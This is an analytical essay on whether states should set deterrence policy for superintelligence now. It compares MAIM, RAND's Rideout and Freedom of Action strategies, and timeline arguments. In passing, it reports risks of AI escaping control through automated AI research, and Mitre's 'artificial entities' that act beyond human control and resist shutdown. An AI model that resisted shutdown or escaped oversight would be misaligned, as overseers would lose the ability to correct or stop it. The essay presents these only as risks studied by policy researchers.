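# Is superintelligence close enough that national deterrence policy must be set now?

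## What the question asks

Superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, and researchers disagree about whether anyone will do so this decade, this century or ever. Some strategists still want governments to settle on a deterrence policy beforehand, because a state that controlled superintelligence, or lost control of it, could threaten every other state. Nuclear powers already use deterrence to dissuade one another from attack. Whether a government needs such a policy for superintelligence now depends on how near the technology is, which act the government wants to deter, and how long it would take to build the means to deter it.

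### AGI, superintelligence and the gap between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as skilled humans across most cognitive work, is a lower bar than superintelligence, but people use both terms loosely. David Frelinger and Karl Mueller, analysts at the US research institute RAND, defined AGI on RAND's podcast *Policy Minded* (2026) as a broad range of possible systems that match or exceed humans at a fairly wide range of functions and can improve themselves with little human help. They said they were not particularly attached to that definition. Their colleague Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, describes superintelligence as AI that performs thousands of functions as well as humans or, in some cases, dramatically better. That is close to what others call AGI. So when one writer expects "AGI by 2030" and another "superintelligence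 by 2030", readers can't tell from the terms alone which claim is bolder.

In this debate, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which might take months or decades.

Suppose two forecasters both expect AGI in 2030 (these figures are invented). One thinks AI systems will then take over AI research and finish the remaining work in a year, so she expects superintelligence in 2031. The other thinks chip factories, electricity supply and slow experiments will delay superintelligence until 2050. Despite agreeing about AGI, they differ by nineteen years on when a superintelligence policy has to be ready. Frelinger and Mueller lean towards the slower picture because they expect AI to develop unevenly across fields, which could make the transition much longer than some people imagine.

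### How deterrence works

To deter an opponent is to dissuade it from an act, either by making the expected costs exceed the gains or by making the act unlikely to succeed. The encyclopedia article *Deterrence theory* puts the condition as an inequality:

$$P(\text{threat carried out}) \times \text{cost of the threat} > P(\text{act succeeds}) \times \text{benefit of the act}$$

Deterrence by punishment works on the left-hand side, by threatening something painful and trying to make the threat believable. Deterrence by denial works on the right-hand side, by lowering the chance of success or the size of the prize. In *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, Swan compares denial to securing a car. A thief will probably try another car if this one has a camera, an anti-theft device or nothing valuable on the seat.

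Some made-up numbers illustrate the difference. A rival values an act at 100 and thinks it has a 60 percent chance of success, so it expects to gain 60. The deterrer threatens to inflict a loss of 200, but the rival sees only a 20 percent chance that the deterrer will follow through, so it expects to lose 40 and goes ahead. If the deterrer can raise that 20 percent to 40, the expected loss rises to 80 and punishment works. If the deterrer instead halves the rival's chance of success, denial works because the expected gain falls to 30, less than the expected loss of 40.

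This sum is hard to apply to superintelligence because nobody knows the benefit. A leader who believes that the first state to build it will dominate all the others may put the benefit so high that hardly any threat outweighs it. The inequality also leaves out what a state loses by holding back when it expects its rival to go ahead regardless. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a game-theoretic model to study this problem. In the model, each rival might prefer that everyone hold back, but neither can be sure that the other will.

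### Deterring what, and with what

Strategists who discuss deterrence and AI often have different acts in mind to deter. A state might want to deter a rival from building superintelligence at all, in which case it would threaten the rival's project while the work was still under way. Carrying out that threat would mean a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from gaining a future capability rather than to forestall an imminent assault.

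A state might instead leave the project alone and deter the rival from using what it builds, for example in a military campaign. Most of the recommendations in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) are of this kind. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to deter AI-fuelled conflict and develop counters to an adversary's AI-enabled forces, and they say they are not trying to restrict the pace of progress. They also want to protect American AI development from disruption by deterring attacks on it. Their method is resilience, a form of denial, because a rival gains little by wrecking a data centre if the owner can shift the work elsewhere within days.

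These aims can conflict, because a government that threatens to sabotage foreign training runs is threatening the kind of attack it hopes to deter at home. The aims also have different deadlines. A threat meant to stop a rival from building superintelligence has to work before the rival finishes, and in practice before the project becomes too dispersed or too well hidden to stop. A threat meant to stop a rival from using superintelligence has to work once the rival has it. Protecting one's own laboratories may be useful long before either deadline, because a rival that merely believes a laboratory is close to superintelligence has a motive to attack it.

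Whichever act a government picks, a threat alone isn't a policy. In *On Deterrence*, a 1980 collection written by military officers, Seaton, Gardner and Porter insisted that deterrence has to take physical form in actions and forces. Their proposed principles included preparedness, credibility, clarity of intent, publicity and negotiation. For AI, a policy would need at least the following:

- Red lines, meaning stated acts or thresholds that will bring a response if a rival crosses them. A line has to name something that an outsider could in principle observe, such as a training run above a certain size.
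- Means of detection. An armoured division is hard to miss, whereas a training run looks from outside much like any other work in a data centre. The RAND researchers add that a government which cannot see into its own AI industry cannot prove to a rival that it is keeping an agreement.
- Means of response that the government can control and that the rival believes it would use.
- Channels of communication, so that the rival knows where the line is, can explain an ambiguous event, and has some reason to think that it will be left in peace if it complies.

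### How the question reached governments

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the central argument. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". The term now means a self-accelerating takeoff in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. Good added the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

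The argument gives a reason to expect acceleration but no way to work out its speed. Each generation might need new hardware, or each improvement might be harder to find than the last. The argument also starts from a machine already beyond every human, so it can't show when the first one will arrive. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that records AI predictions. His mistake about the date doesn't refute his reasoning about what such a machine could do, but a government that had planned around that date would have been decades early.

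The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, submitted its *2024 Report to Congress* on 19 November 2024. All twelve members voted for the report. The first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The recommendation defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first half of this definition describes something like AGI, and the second half something like superintelligence. The recommendation sets no date for either.

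Deterrence entered the debate in March 2025, when "Superintelligence Strategy" proposed that states threaten sabotage to stop one another's bids for AI dominance. The paper called this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and modeled it on nuclear mutual assured destruction.

By late 2026 heads of government were discussing the subject in public. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that on 20 November, a day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Four days earlier *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, had warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers take the phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", and the journal did not call for slowing down. *Trump's Super Intelligence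 Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) describes a new body under the Director of National Intelligence that has 120 days to assess AI's risks and recommend what the federal government's role should be, so its report should come in early 2027. None of this is a deterrence policy in the sense above, but governments are now choosing what to prepare for.

### What would make "now" the right answer

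Warning time is the time between clear signs that superintelligence is coming and its arrival. Lead time is how long a policy takes to work once a government decides to adopt it. A government that waits for those signs will be ready in time only if warning time is longer than lead time.

Deterrence can take years to establish. On RAND's podcast, Mueller recalled that each superpower feared a disarming surprise attack in the 1950s, and that the fear eased only in the later 1960s, when both arsenals were survivable enough. That change depended mostly on building weapons, so it may be a poor guide to AI. A president could announce a red line in an afternoon, but developing the means to detect a violation might take years.

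The latest safe time to decide is the assumed arrival date minus the lead time. The figures below are again invented and take December 2026 as the starting point.

| Superintelligence arrives | Lead time of the policy | Latest date to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 6 years | 2023 |
| 2033 | 6 years | 2027 |
| 2033 | 2 years | 2031 |
| 2050 | 6 years | 2044 |

Only the second row clearly supports deciding now. The last two rows leave time to learn more. In the top row, a six-year policy begun today would be ready around the end of 2032, some three years too late, so the government would do better to look for something quicker, even though people usually take a very short timeline as the best argument for acting at once. If the aim is to stop a rival from building superintelligence, every date in the right-hand column moves earlier, because the threat has to work before the project succeeds.

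The case for setting deterrence policy now therefore depends on when superintelligence, rather than AGI, will arrive and on how long the policy would take to put in place. It also depends on whether the policy would work. If nobody can detect a violation, or the rival doesn't believe the threat, then a near date and a long lead time are reasons to do something, but not to choose deterrence. No one has a single date for superintelligence, only a spread of probabilities, and how likely early arrival must be before a government should act depends on how much harm would come from acting too early or too late.

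Preparing for superintelligence requires much less evidence that it is close than setting deterrence policy does. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) declines to guess whether AGI will come in a few years, in a few decades or never, but still concludes that the consequences would be grave enough for the US government to start getting ready. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of deliberately pacing AI development outweigh the downsides. They still want preparation, because without it their preferred version of pacing would be impossible to carry out later, and they look for steps that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks prove unlikely. A no-regret measure is one worth taking whether superintelligence comes soon, late or never. Better monitoring of the AI industry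 might qualify, but a public threat to attack another country's data centres would not.

Experts hold "strong and diverging views" on the speed of AI progress and on the right policy, according to RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026). On deterrence, they fall into roughly four camps. The first holds that superintelligence may be only years away and that states must settle their red lines and threats before it comes. The second wants to prepare while keeping options open. Chessen's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path* (2026) takes this view, arguing that committing too early forecloses choices just as committing too late does. The third camp, the sceptics, thinks superintelligence is too distant or too vague to plan around. Mazarr and Agachi's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2025) agrees with them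 only in small part, expecting that AI's effect on national power may take longer to emerge than some enthusiasts claim. The fourth accepts that superintelligence may be near but rejects deterrence as the response. Its members prefer a ban, a coordinated slowdown, a race to win or, in Mazarr's case, mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

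## The case for setting deterrence policy now

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that introduced MAIM in March 2025, also argues at length for settling threats and red lines before superintelligence arrives. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They want governments to deter rivals from seeking AI dominance, to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and small pariah states, and to stay competitive, partly by making AI chips at home. They describe deterrence as the paper's principal idea. It is also the only part of the strategy that involves threatening another great power, so it needs the most justification.

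### The argument, step by step

The authors don't number their premises, but the reasoning runs like this:

1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence would threaten the survival of its rivals.
2. A state that lost control of superintelligence would threaten everyone's survival, including its own.
3. Rivals are able to sabotage a project that is heading for superintelligence.
4. Rivals will therefore threaten to sabotage it.
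5. A state that expects sabotage has little to gain from a bid for dominance, so the threat can deter the bid.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the same argument into three claims and two conclusions. It summarises the argument as predicting that countries will forcibly stop one another with cyberattacks or even physical strikes. But if deterrence works, nobody attacks, because nobody makes a bid for superintelligence. If great powers regularly wrecked each other's data centres, step 4 would have come true and step 5 would have failed.

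Sole possession of superintelligence is dangerous because of what it might do for weapons research. Hendrycks and his co-authors treat superintelligence mainly as a way to speed up the invention of all weapons. With what they call "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its opponents while their nuclear arsenals remained intact, for instance by crippling their infrastructure through a cyberattack. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralise those arsenals by locating submarines and mobile launchers or by building a missile defence that works.

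Nobody knows whether any of this is possible. In an interview for the national security site Lawfare, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks tried to shift the burden of proof to doubters. He argued that anyone who expects superintelligence to leave the balance of power unchanged is betting that extra intelligence has no destabilising breakthroughs left to find. Fear of such a breakthrough is enough to matter for deterrence, because a government that believes its arsenal is about to become useless may resort to sabotage whether or not it is right.

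The danger of losing control comes from an "intelligence recursion", the term *Superintelligence Strategy* uses for AI research and development done entirely by AI systems. The paper argues that a state running one at full speed would very probably lose control of it, because today's safeguards are unreliable and nobody can safely rehearse the later stages. It also notes that the three most-cited AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, consider an intelligence explosion a credible risk, though their view is better evidence that loss of control is possible than that it is very probable. Competition would increase the danger. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere, whereas officials in an AI race might accept a risk above ten percent rather than come second. The risk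 of losing control also gives a rival a motive for sabotage, even if it completely trusts the builder's intentions.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals could sabotage an AI project because such projects are exposed. A data centre above ground has no defence against hypersonic missiles. Burying it could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could interfere during the building work. A government also could not easily hide such a project. Hendrycks told Frazier that satellites would see a vast data centre in the desert, and that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers vanished.

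The historical evidence that states would make the threat is mixed. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack happened. Fear of a rising rival evidently makes governments think about prevention, but these cases don't show that they go through with it. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay that accompanied the paper, usefully points out that Vladimir Putin has little chance of building superintelligence first. He would still have reason to threaten whoever was about to build it.

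Step 5 depends on how much a leader values dominance. MAIM combines denial with punishment, since sabotage makes the bid less likely to succeed and also destroys an expensive project. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a leader values dominance at 1,000 and the project itself at 50. A 5 percent chance of dominance is then worth as much as the project, so sabotage has to succeed more than 95 times in 100 before the bid stops being worthwhile. A leader who takes loss of control seriously will expect less from winning, so a less reliable threat is enough. The paper's two claims about danger therefore have opposite effects on deterrence. A state is harder to deter the more completely superintelligence would dominate rivals, but easier to deter the more likely superintelligence is to escape everyone's control, provided leaders believe that it could.

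### What a MAIM policy would contain

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible actions on an escalation ladder. At the bottom, intelligence agencies spy on a rival's developers. One rung up, they covertly sabotage training runs so that the results disappoint. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants come next, followed by physical attacks on the same targets. Broader hostilities, including threats to assets unrelated to AI, are at the top.

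*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that physical attacks are probably unnecessary and favors expanding governments' means of cyberattack, some of which leave few traces and cause little diplomatic damage. But attacks that are hard to detect are also hard to use as a deterrent, because developers who mistake sabotage for an ordinary software fault lose time without learning that they have crossed a line. Covert action can delay one project without discouraging the next, unless the governments concerned have already told each other what to expect.

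Several further measures are meant to keep the threat credible and to stop it from growing into a war:

- Governments should tell each other where the rungs of the ladder are, so that neither side takes an attack on an AI project for the opening of something larger.
- Developers should put large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos.
- Rivals should allow inspection of data centres, so that an attacker could tell a bid for superintelligence from a chatbot service and leave the latter alone. The authors' precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, under which states accepted unarmed surveillance flights. They also suggest, more speculatively, that AI inspectors could examine a facility's code and report only whether it complies.
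- Governments should agree not to fortify data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.
- States should stop the smuggling of AI chips, because a threat has little hold over an extremist group that doesn't weigh costs as a government does.

The inspections and the ban on fortification preserve mutual vulnerability, so MAIM conflicts with other advice on AI deterrence. Hendrycks doesn't want American AI companies to try to make themselves impenetrable to Chinese spies. He told Frazier that the attempt would take many years, damage the companies' competitiveness and make the situation less stable. Frelinger and Mueller, by contrast, recommend resilience. In a MAIM regime, resilience would act like a missile shield, because sabotage can't deter a government that can withstand it. The two policies require different buildings in different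 places, so switching from one to the other is costly.

*Superintelligence Strategy* expresses the hope that the standoff will postpone superintelligence until the great powers can run a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated division of the benefits. The standoff isn't intended to last for decades. MAIM is thus a way to control who builds superintelligence and how, and it doesn't rule out that someone eventually will.

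### Why the threat has to precede the capability

A threat to stop a rival's project has to work before the project succeeds. After that, if the claim about sole possession is right, the rival may be able to block any sabotage or retaliate with weapons nobody else has. The period in which a threat can work ends even earlier, because the paper predicts that competitors will disable a project before it nears completion.

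The rival also has to know about the red line before reaching it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that each side's readiness to act must be "common knowledge", and the TIME essay calls for the United States to make clear that any rival's destabilising project will provoke retaliation. If China crosses a line that Washington has never declared, Washington must either attack without warning or let it pass, and China will have had no chance to hold back. Late notice is nearly as bad, because a state that has already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a project, and told its public why, will find it harder to stop than one that hasn't started building.

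Another argument for acting now is that AI could advance faster than governments can respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a hypothetical AI system that does world-class research at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. Together, the copies would do the work of a million researchers, but even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into one year. At that rate, a government that took two years to build a monitoring agency would open it after twenty years' worth of progress at the old pace. In the Lawfare interview, Hendrycks also imagined a state that starts such a process and has superintelligence about a year later.

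These figures are illustrative, and researchers disagree about how fast a takeoff would be. But if the first unmistakable sign is the start of fully automated research, and superintelligence follows a year later, governments would have only a year's warning. Anything that takes longer to set up, such as an inspection arrangement with China or a new generation of remote data centres, would have to be in place before that sign appears.

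These arguments establish that the policy should come before the capability, but not when work on it should start. The same reasoning was available in 1965, when Good wrote about the ultraintelligent machine. To justify starting now, one also needs some reason to think that the recursion could begin before a policy started today would be ready.

### Why now, and by when

Frazier first asked Hendrycks why the three had chosen that moment. Hendrycks replied that AI had entered a "reasoning paradigm", with systems improving very quickly at software engineering and other technical work. He said AI might become much more prominent by the middle of 2025, and he wanted decision-makers who asked what to do to find "at least something lying around". He added that the competition between the United States and China had become much closer. The previous year's proposal, a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence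 first and dictate terms, had relied on a large and lasting American lead, which no longer looked safe to assume.

This is a good reason to publish a strategy. It is a weaker reason for a government to adopt one, because a public threat against another nuclear power, unlike a published idea, can't sit unused for years with almost no harm. The narrowing lead is a stronger argument because it doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. If neither country can count on winning, each has more to fear from a race and more to gain from a rule that stops both.

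Neither the paper's case for deterrence nor the TIME essay gives a year for the arrival of superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI researchers now anticipate it and that the strategy is for "the years ahead". Hendrycks came closest to a date in the interview, when he described what Schmidt calls the San Francisco school, the people who expect very powerful AI soon. He said that such AI, along with large waves of automation, was "potentially this decade", and that AGI could come within a few years. These remarks allow for superintelligence before 2030 but don't predict it or give its probability, so they can't be used to work out the latest safe date for a decision.

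The authors might reply that they don't need a date because they prefer to watch for particular capabilities. An appendix to the paper calls AGI too vague to be useful and lists three capabilities to track: highly sophisticated cyberattack skills, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Autonomous research matters most for MAIM, since the authors expect superintelligence to emerge from it. Hendrycks thinks virology skills give the superpowers a reason to cooperate against terrorists rather than sabotage each other.

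The best argument for setting deterrence policy now seems to be that a government can draw a red line without knowing when superintelligence will arrive. It could declare that it will not tolerate a rival's unsupervised attempt at fully automated AI research, and the declaration would mean the same in 2028 as in 2045. If no rival makes the attempt, the government never has to enforce it. But the means to detect a violation take money and time to build, and how much of either to spend this year still depends on how soon someone might try.

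### If MAIM already exists, what is there to decide?

*Superintelligence Strategy* states in its abstract that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" facing the AI superpowers, and a later heading calls it the default regime. This raises the question of why anybody would need to set a policy. The authors are more cautious elsewhere. The paper's appendix describes MAIM as a dynamic that "may soon exist", and in TIME they write that they expect it "will become" the default. Hendrycks told Frazier that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he didn't think the idea was on China's radar.

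Distinguishing vulnerability from deterrence resolves most of the contradiction. If sabotage is as easy as the paper claims, the vulnerability already exists. But deterrence exists only when leaders know about the vulnerability and expect a rival to exploit it, and by Hendrycks's own account Chinese leaders weren't yet thinking that way in March 2025. The paper grants this when it says that states must "collectively recognize" their situation. By that standard, "already describes" was an overstatement, because only the basis for a deterrence regime existed.

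The claim that MAIM arises by default weakens the case for urgency. If sabotage is easy and every great power can see that it is, governments will recognise the situation as AI advances and can state their red lines when a rival's project begins to look threatening. *Superintelligence Strategy* even counts it as an advantage that MAIM needs no lengthy treaty negotiations. The paper's answer has to be that an unmanaged standoff is dangerous. It compares the standoff with the Cold War, in which mutual deterrence looked like a natural result of stockpiling weapons but turned out to need deliberate upkeep.

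The policy that proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) want now is mostly the upkeep of deterrence, and parts of that take time. Governments have to negotiate inspections, and companies that build a data centre beside a city can't move it later. Cyber capabilities also need constant renewal. Proponents want to measure MAIM's strength by the number of critical undisclosed software flaws that a state could use to disable a major AI project. These flaws lose their value when software makers find and repair them, so a state can't store them for decades as it stores warheads.

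The authors also deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities, comparing themselves to the analysts who described mutual assured destruction without recommending nuclear war. The denial is fair as far as attacks go, but the TIME essay does call for the United States to threaten retaliation, expand its cyberattack capabilities and step up surveillance of adversaries' AI programmes. MAIM therefore includes policy recommendations as well as description.

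### Rehearsing an intervention

One can favour early planning without believing that superintelligence is near. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He makes no judgement about whether or when AGI will emerge, but imagines that it is imminent or already exists and asks what Washington and Beijing would then have to decide. One of his nine recommendations is that officials rehearse deciding when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from building AGI. He also recommends a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, and diplomatic channels with China that put AGI on the agenda.

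None of the nine recommendations in Stokes's report is to carry out a strike, though much of the press coverage focused on bombing. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presented the report as a proposal to do so. The passages it quotes come from a graded list of options, in which Stokes suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation and calls missiles and bombs "the final option", the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. TechRadar also says he suggests that AGI is inevitable, but he explicitly leaves that question open in his executive summary.

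He still wants Washington to consider strikes as an option, and the distinction may not reassure a reader in Beijing. *Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, treated the report as evidence that extreme ideas could pass from think tanks into official policy, and likened talk of force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism. This is a small example of why Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to explain the escalation ladder themselves. China has now heard about strikes, the top rung, from an unofficial report and a run of headlines, with no official statement of what would lead the United States to carry them out.

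TechRadar reports that Iran's missile strikes on Amazon cloud facilities, a recent precedent for attacks on data centres, knocked some American military capabilities offline. The strikes support the claim that data centres are vulnerable, but they are poor evidence that a government would bomb a nuclear power in peacetime because of a training run.

Stokes differs from the MAIM argument on points that affect when to set deterrence policy. He writes about AGI, a lower bar than superintelligence, and argues that a state which built it would not automatically gain geopolitical dominance. The state would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, which might sometimes prove unworkable. If he is right, a government that carries out its threat when a rival reaches AGI could start a war over much less than the MAIM argument assumes is at stake. He also doubts that Beijing is racing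 as single-mindedly as many in Washington assume, and there is less need for a deterrent if China isn't seeking dominance through AGI. CNAS describes AGI as a rising priority for China but not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and adds that it might never become one.

He also recommends that the United States plan for prevention to fail by preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. A threat to stop the project would be of no use in that case. He warns that the emergence of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable, which would make any policy built on red lines hard to apply, because a government might be unable to tell when a rival had crossed one.

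## The case for preparing without committing to one strategy

Some researchers, many of them at RAND, want governments to spend money and make plans now without committing to deterrence or any other single doctrine. A government that only wants to be ready has less to fear from an AGI that arrives unnoticed than a government that has to enforce a red line.

### Five problems and no date

An early version of this view reached the US Senate in March 2025. Jim Mitre, who then directed RAND's work on global and emerging risks, testified to a subcommittee on *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), drawing on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. He asked what the government would do if a leading laboratory announced, within the next few years, a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of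 human ones. The five problems are these:

- **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give one state a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot strike back in kind.
- **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change the balance of power more broadly, for instance by favouring armies that hide over armies that search. Mitre thinks military history suggests that adopting a new technology matters more than getting to it first.
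- **Empowered nonexperts.** A "malicious mentor" could talk an amateur through making a dangerous weapon. Knowing how to build one isn't the same as building it, but advances in related fields are making the building easier too.
- **Artificial entities.** AGI might act on its own in the world, beyond human control, and in the extreme case resist being turned off.
- **Instability.** The race for AGI might bring on the conflict that each side fears, because leaders act on what they believe about a rival's progress and intentions.

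Mitre gave no date for any of this. When a RAND interviewer asked him about the most plausible course of AI over the next five years, he answered, "To be honest, I don't know." He considered it enough that AGI is plausible and the stakes are high. That supports some preparation but doesn't establish how much. Other dangers are also plausible and grave, and Mitre named synthetic biology and China in the same interview.

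A stronger reason not to wait for a forecast is that some of the problems on his list can arise without AGI. Leaders can start a crisis because they wrongly believe a rival is about to win, and a malicious mentor needs skill in only one dangerous field. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold to AGI unknown and "potentially unknowable", and expect increasingly advanced AI to transform economies and militaries regardless of when companies cross it. The date still matters a great deal for wonder weapons, the problem that MAIM's proponents worry about most.

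The list also explains why Mitre distrusts single doctrines. A Manhattan Project for AGI makes sense if the only goal is to keep the American lead, but it might spur China to race and make the world less stable. A moratorium deals with rogue AI but might let another country pull ahead. By the same test, threatening sabotage addresses wonder weapons and loss of control, but it could worsen instability and does little about amateurs whom an AI helps to do harm.

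RAND has since sounded more urgent. Matan Chorev, who now holds Mitre's old post, said in RAND's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026) that transformative change is coming, "potentially very soon", and that failing to prepare for it invites failure. He was speaking of transformative change in general, which is a weaker claim than saying superintelligence is near. He also cautioned against arguing that everything we know about the world disappears overnight.

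### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller, whose AGI Rideout strategy appeared in April 2026, focus on the fifth problem. They argue that leaders who expect the first country with AGI to dominate the world will put winning ahead of stability and judge a rival by what it might be able to do in a few years. Frelinger told RAND's podcast that this makes countries unpredictable, since Washington and Beijing can each misread the other and frighten themselves about the consequences of AGI.

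Some evidence for this comes from a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US government on a fictional AGI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Players in a game risk nothing, and those participants may have been more hawkish to begin with. Still, one would expect the belief to have a similar effect on real officials who thought they were running out of time.

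Frelinger and Mueller compare the transition to shooting the rapids rather than rowing in a regatta, where the aim is to keep the boat upright whatever comes. Technological progress has its own momentum, governments can influence it only a little, and nobody knows the course it will take. A strategy is therefore fragile if it depends on choosing the speed of AI development or on knowing when the dangerous period begins.

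Frelinger and Mueller propose building resilience at home and developing counters to an adversary's AI-enabled forces. For resilience, Mazarr suggests dispersing and concealing parts of the AI infrastructure, hardening and actively defending the rest, and building in spare capacity. The military counters would have to evolve along with the adversary's forces, so that a sudden improvement in those forces doesn't tempt the adversary to attack.

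Both kinds of preparation are forms of denial, and they could reassure American leaders as well as Chinese ones. If a Chinese laboratory were six months from AGI, an American president who trusted the country's defences would have less reason to order a desperate strike. Neither requires the United States to declare which training runs it will not tolerate, or to detect them.

The word "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy, where it meant being resilient enough not to have to respond at once to an incoming weapon. Frelinger, who started at RAND as a nuclear analyst, values the time this gave leaders. The system could better tolerate mistakes and misunderstandings once they no longer had to get everything right in a single decision.

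The Rideout strategy can work without a predicted date for superintelligence, but only if the transition is survivable. If the first superintelligence could design a weapon that no countermeasure can stop, spare data centres would help little. Chorev offers some reason to doubt that one country could dominate so completely. He and his colleague Salman Ahmed found that great powers will have a harder time than they hoped turning an AI lead into geopolitical dominance, because they will still depend on others for resources, inputs and markets. This argument seems sound for advanced AI in something like today's economy, but it is less reassuring about AI vastly better than humans, which might find substitutes for much of what its owner now buys abroad.

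### Seven strategies and five unknowns

Matt Chessen's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage*, published by RAND in September 2026, makes a more ambitious case for flexibility. Chessen calls his strategy Freedom of Action. He describes seven archetypal strategies for superintelligence and argues that each relies on unresolved assumptions and "carries a pathology".

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, summarises the seven and the five uncertainties behind them:

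- How close is AI to being so dangerous that the risks outweigh the benefits?
- Can humans and advanced AI coexist in a stable way?
- Can states cooperate to restrain development?
- Can one actor gain a decisive strategic advantage?
- Can a state suppress AI programmes, its rivals' or its own, through controls on technology?

The table pairs each strategy with the uncertainty it seems to depend on most. The second column follows Clark. The last two are inferences from the five uncertainties, not RAND's own diagnoses.

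| Strategy | What the United States would do | What has to be true | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' | A decisive lead is possible and America can keep it | Rivals catch up and now regard America as a threat |
| Co-development | Build safe superintelligence with a consortium that includes China | Rivals can verify each other's restraint | A partner takes the shared knowledge and races in secret |
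| Preparedness | Rely on voluntary commitments, independent evaluation, phased release and the capacity to recover | Accidents stay small enough to recover from | Informal coordination fails at the first large disaster |
| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable global halt above set thresholds | States can agree on a halt and detect cheating | Countries that comply fall behind one that cheats |
| Deterrence | Halt its own frontier work above set thresholds and prevent or destroy foreign programmes | Suppression works | America gives up its lead, risks a war and still fails to stop the rival |
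| Continuity of society | Build scattered, self-sustaining settlements hardened against AI | Prevention has failed and coexistence is impossible | Most people go unprotected, and the effort may have been unnecessary |
| Acceleration | Let markets and rapid iteration make AI safe | Developers can learn from their mistakes in time | An early mistake is irreversible |

Unlike RAND's Deterrence, MAIM lets every great power keep developing AI as long as it doesn't try to dominate the others. Some objections apply to both, notably that suppression may not work. The objection that America would give up its lead applies mainly to RAND's version.

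Only the first of the five uncertainties is about time. Even if everyone knew superintelligence would arrive in 2033, a government would still have to choose between a moratorium, a joint project with China and an attempt at dominance, and the right choice would depend on whether restraint, coexistence and a decisive lead are possible. Clark quotes RAND as saying that close danger favours strategies which buy time and build defences, so a forecast can narrow the options, but it isn't enough to show that deterrence is the right one.

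This is also why committing early to one strategy can undermine the others. If the United States halts its frontier work to pursue Deterrence and suppression then proves impossible, it will have lost the lead that Dominance requires. Several years of trying to suppress Chinese AI would make Beijing an unlikely partner in Co-development. Committing late can limit other options. A moratorium is impossible until someone invents a way to verify it, and an agreement to inspect data centres is much less useful after a rival has learned to hide them.

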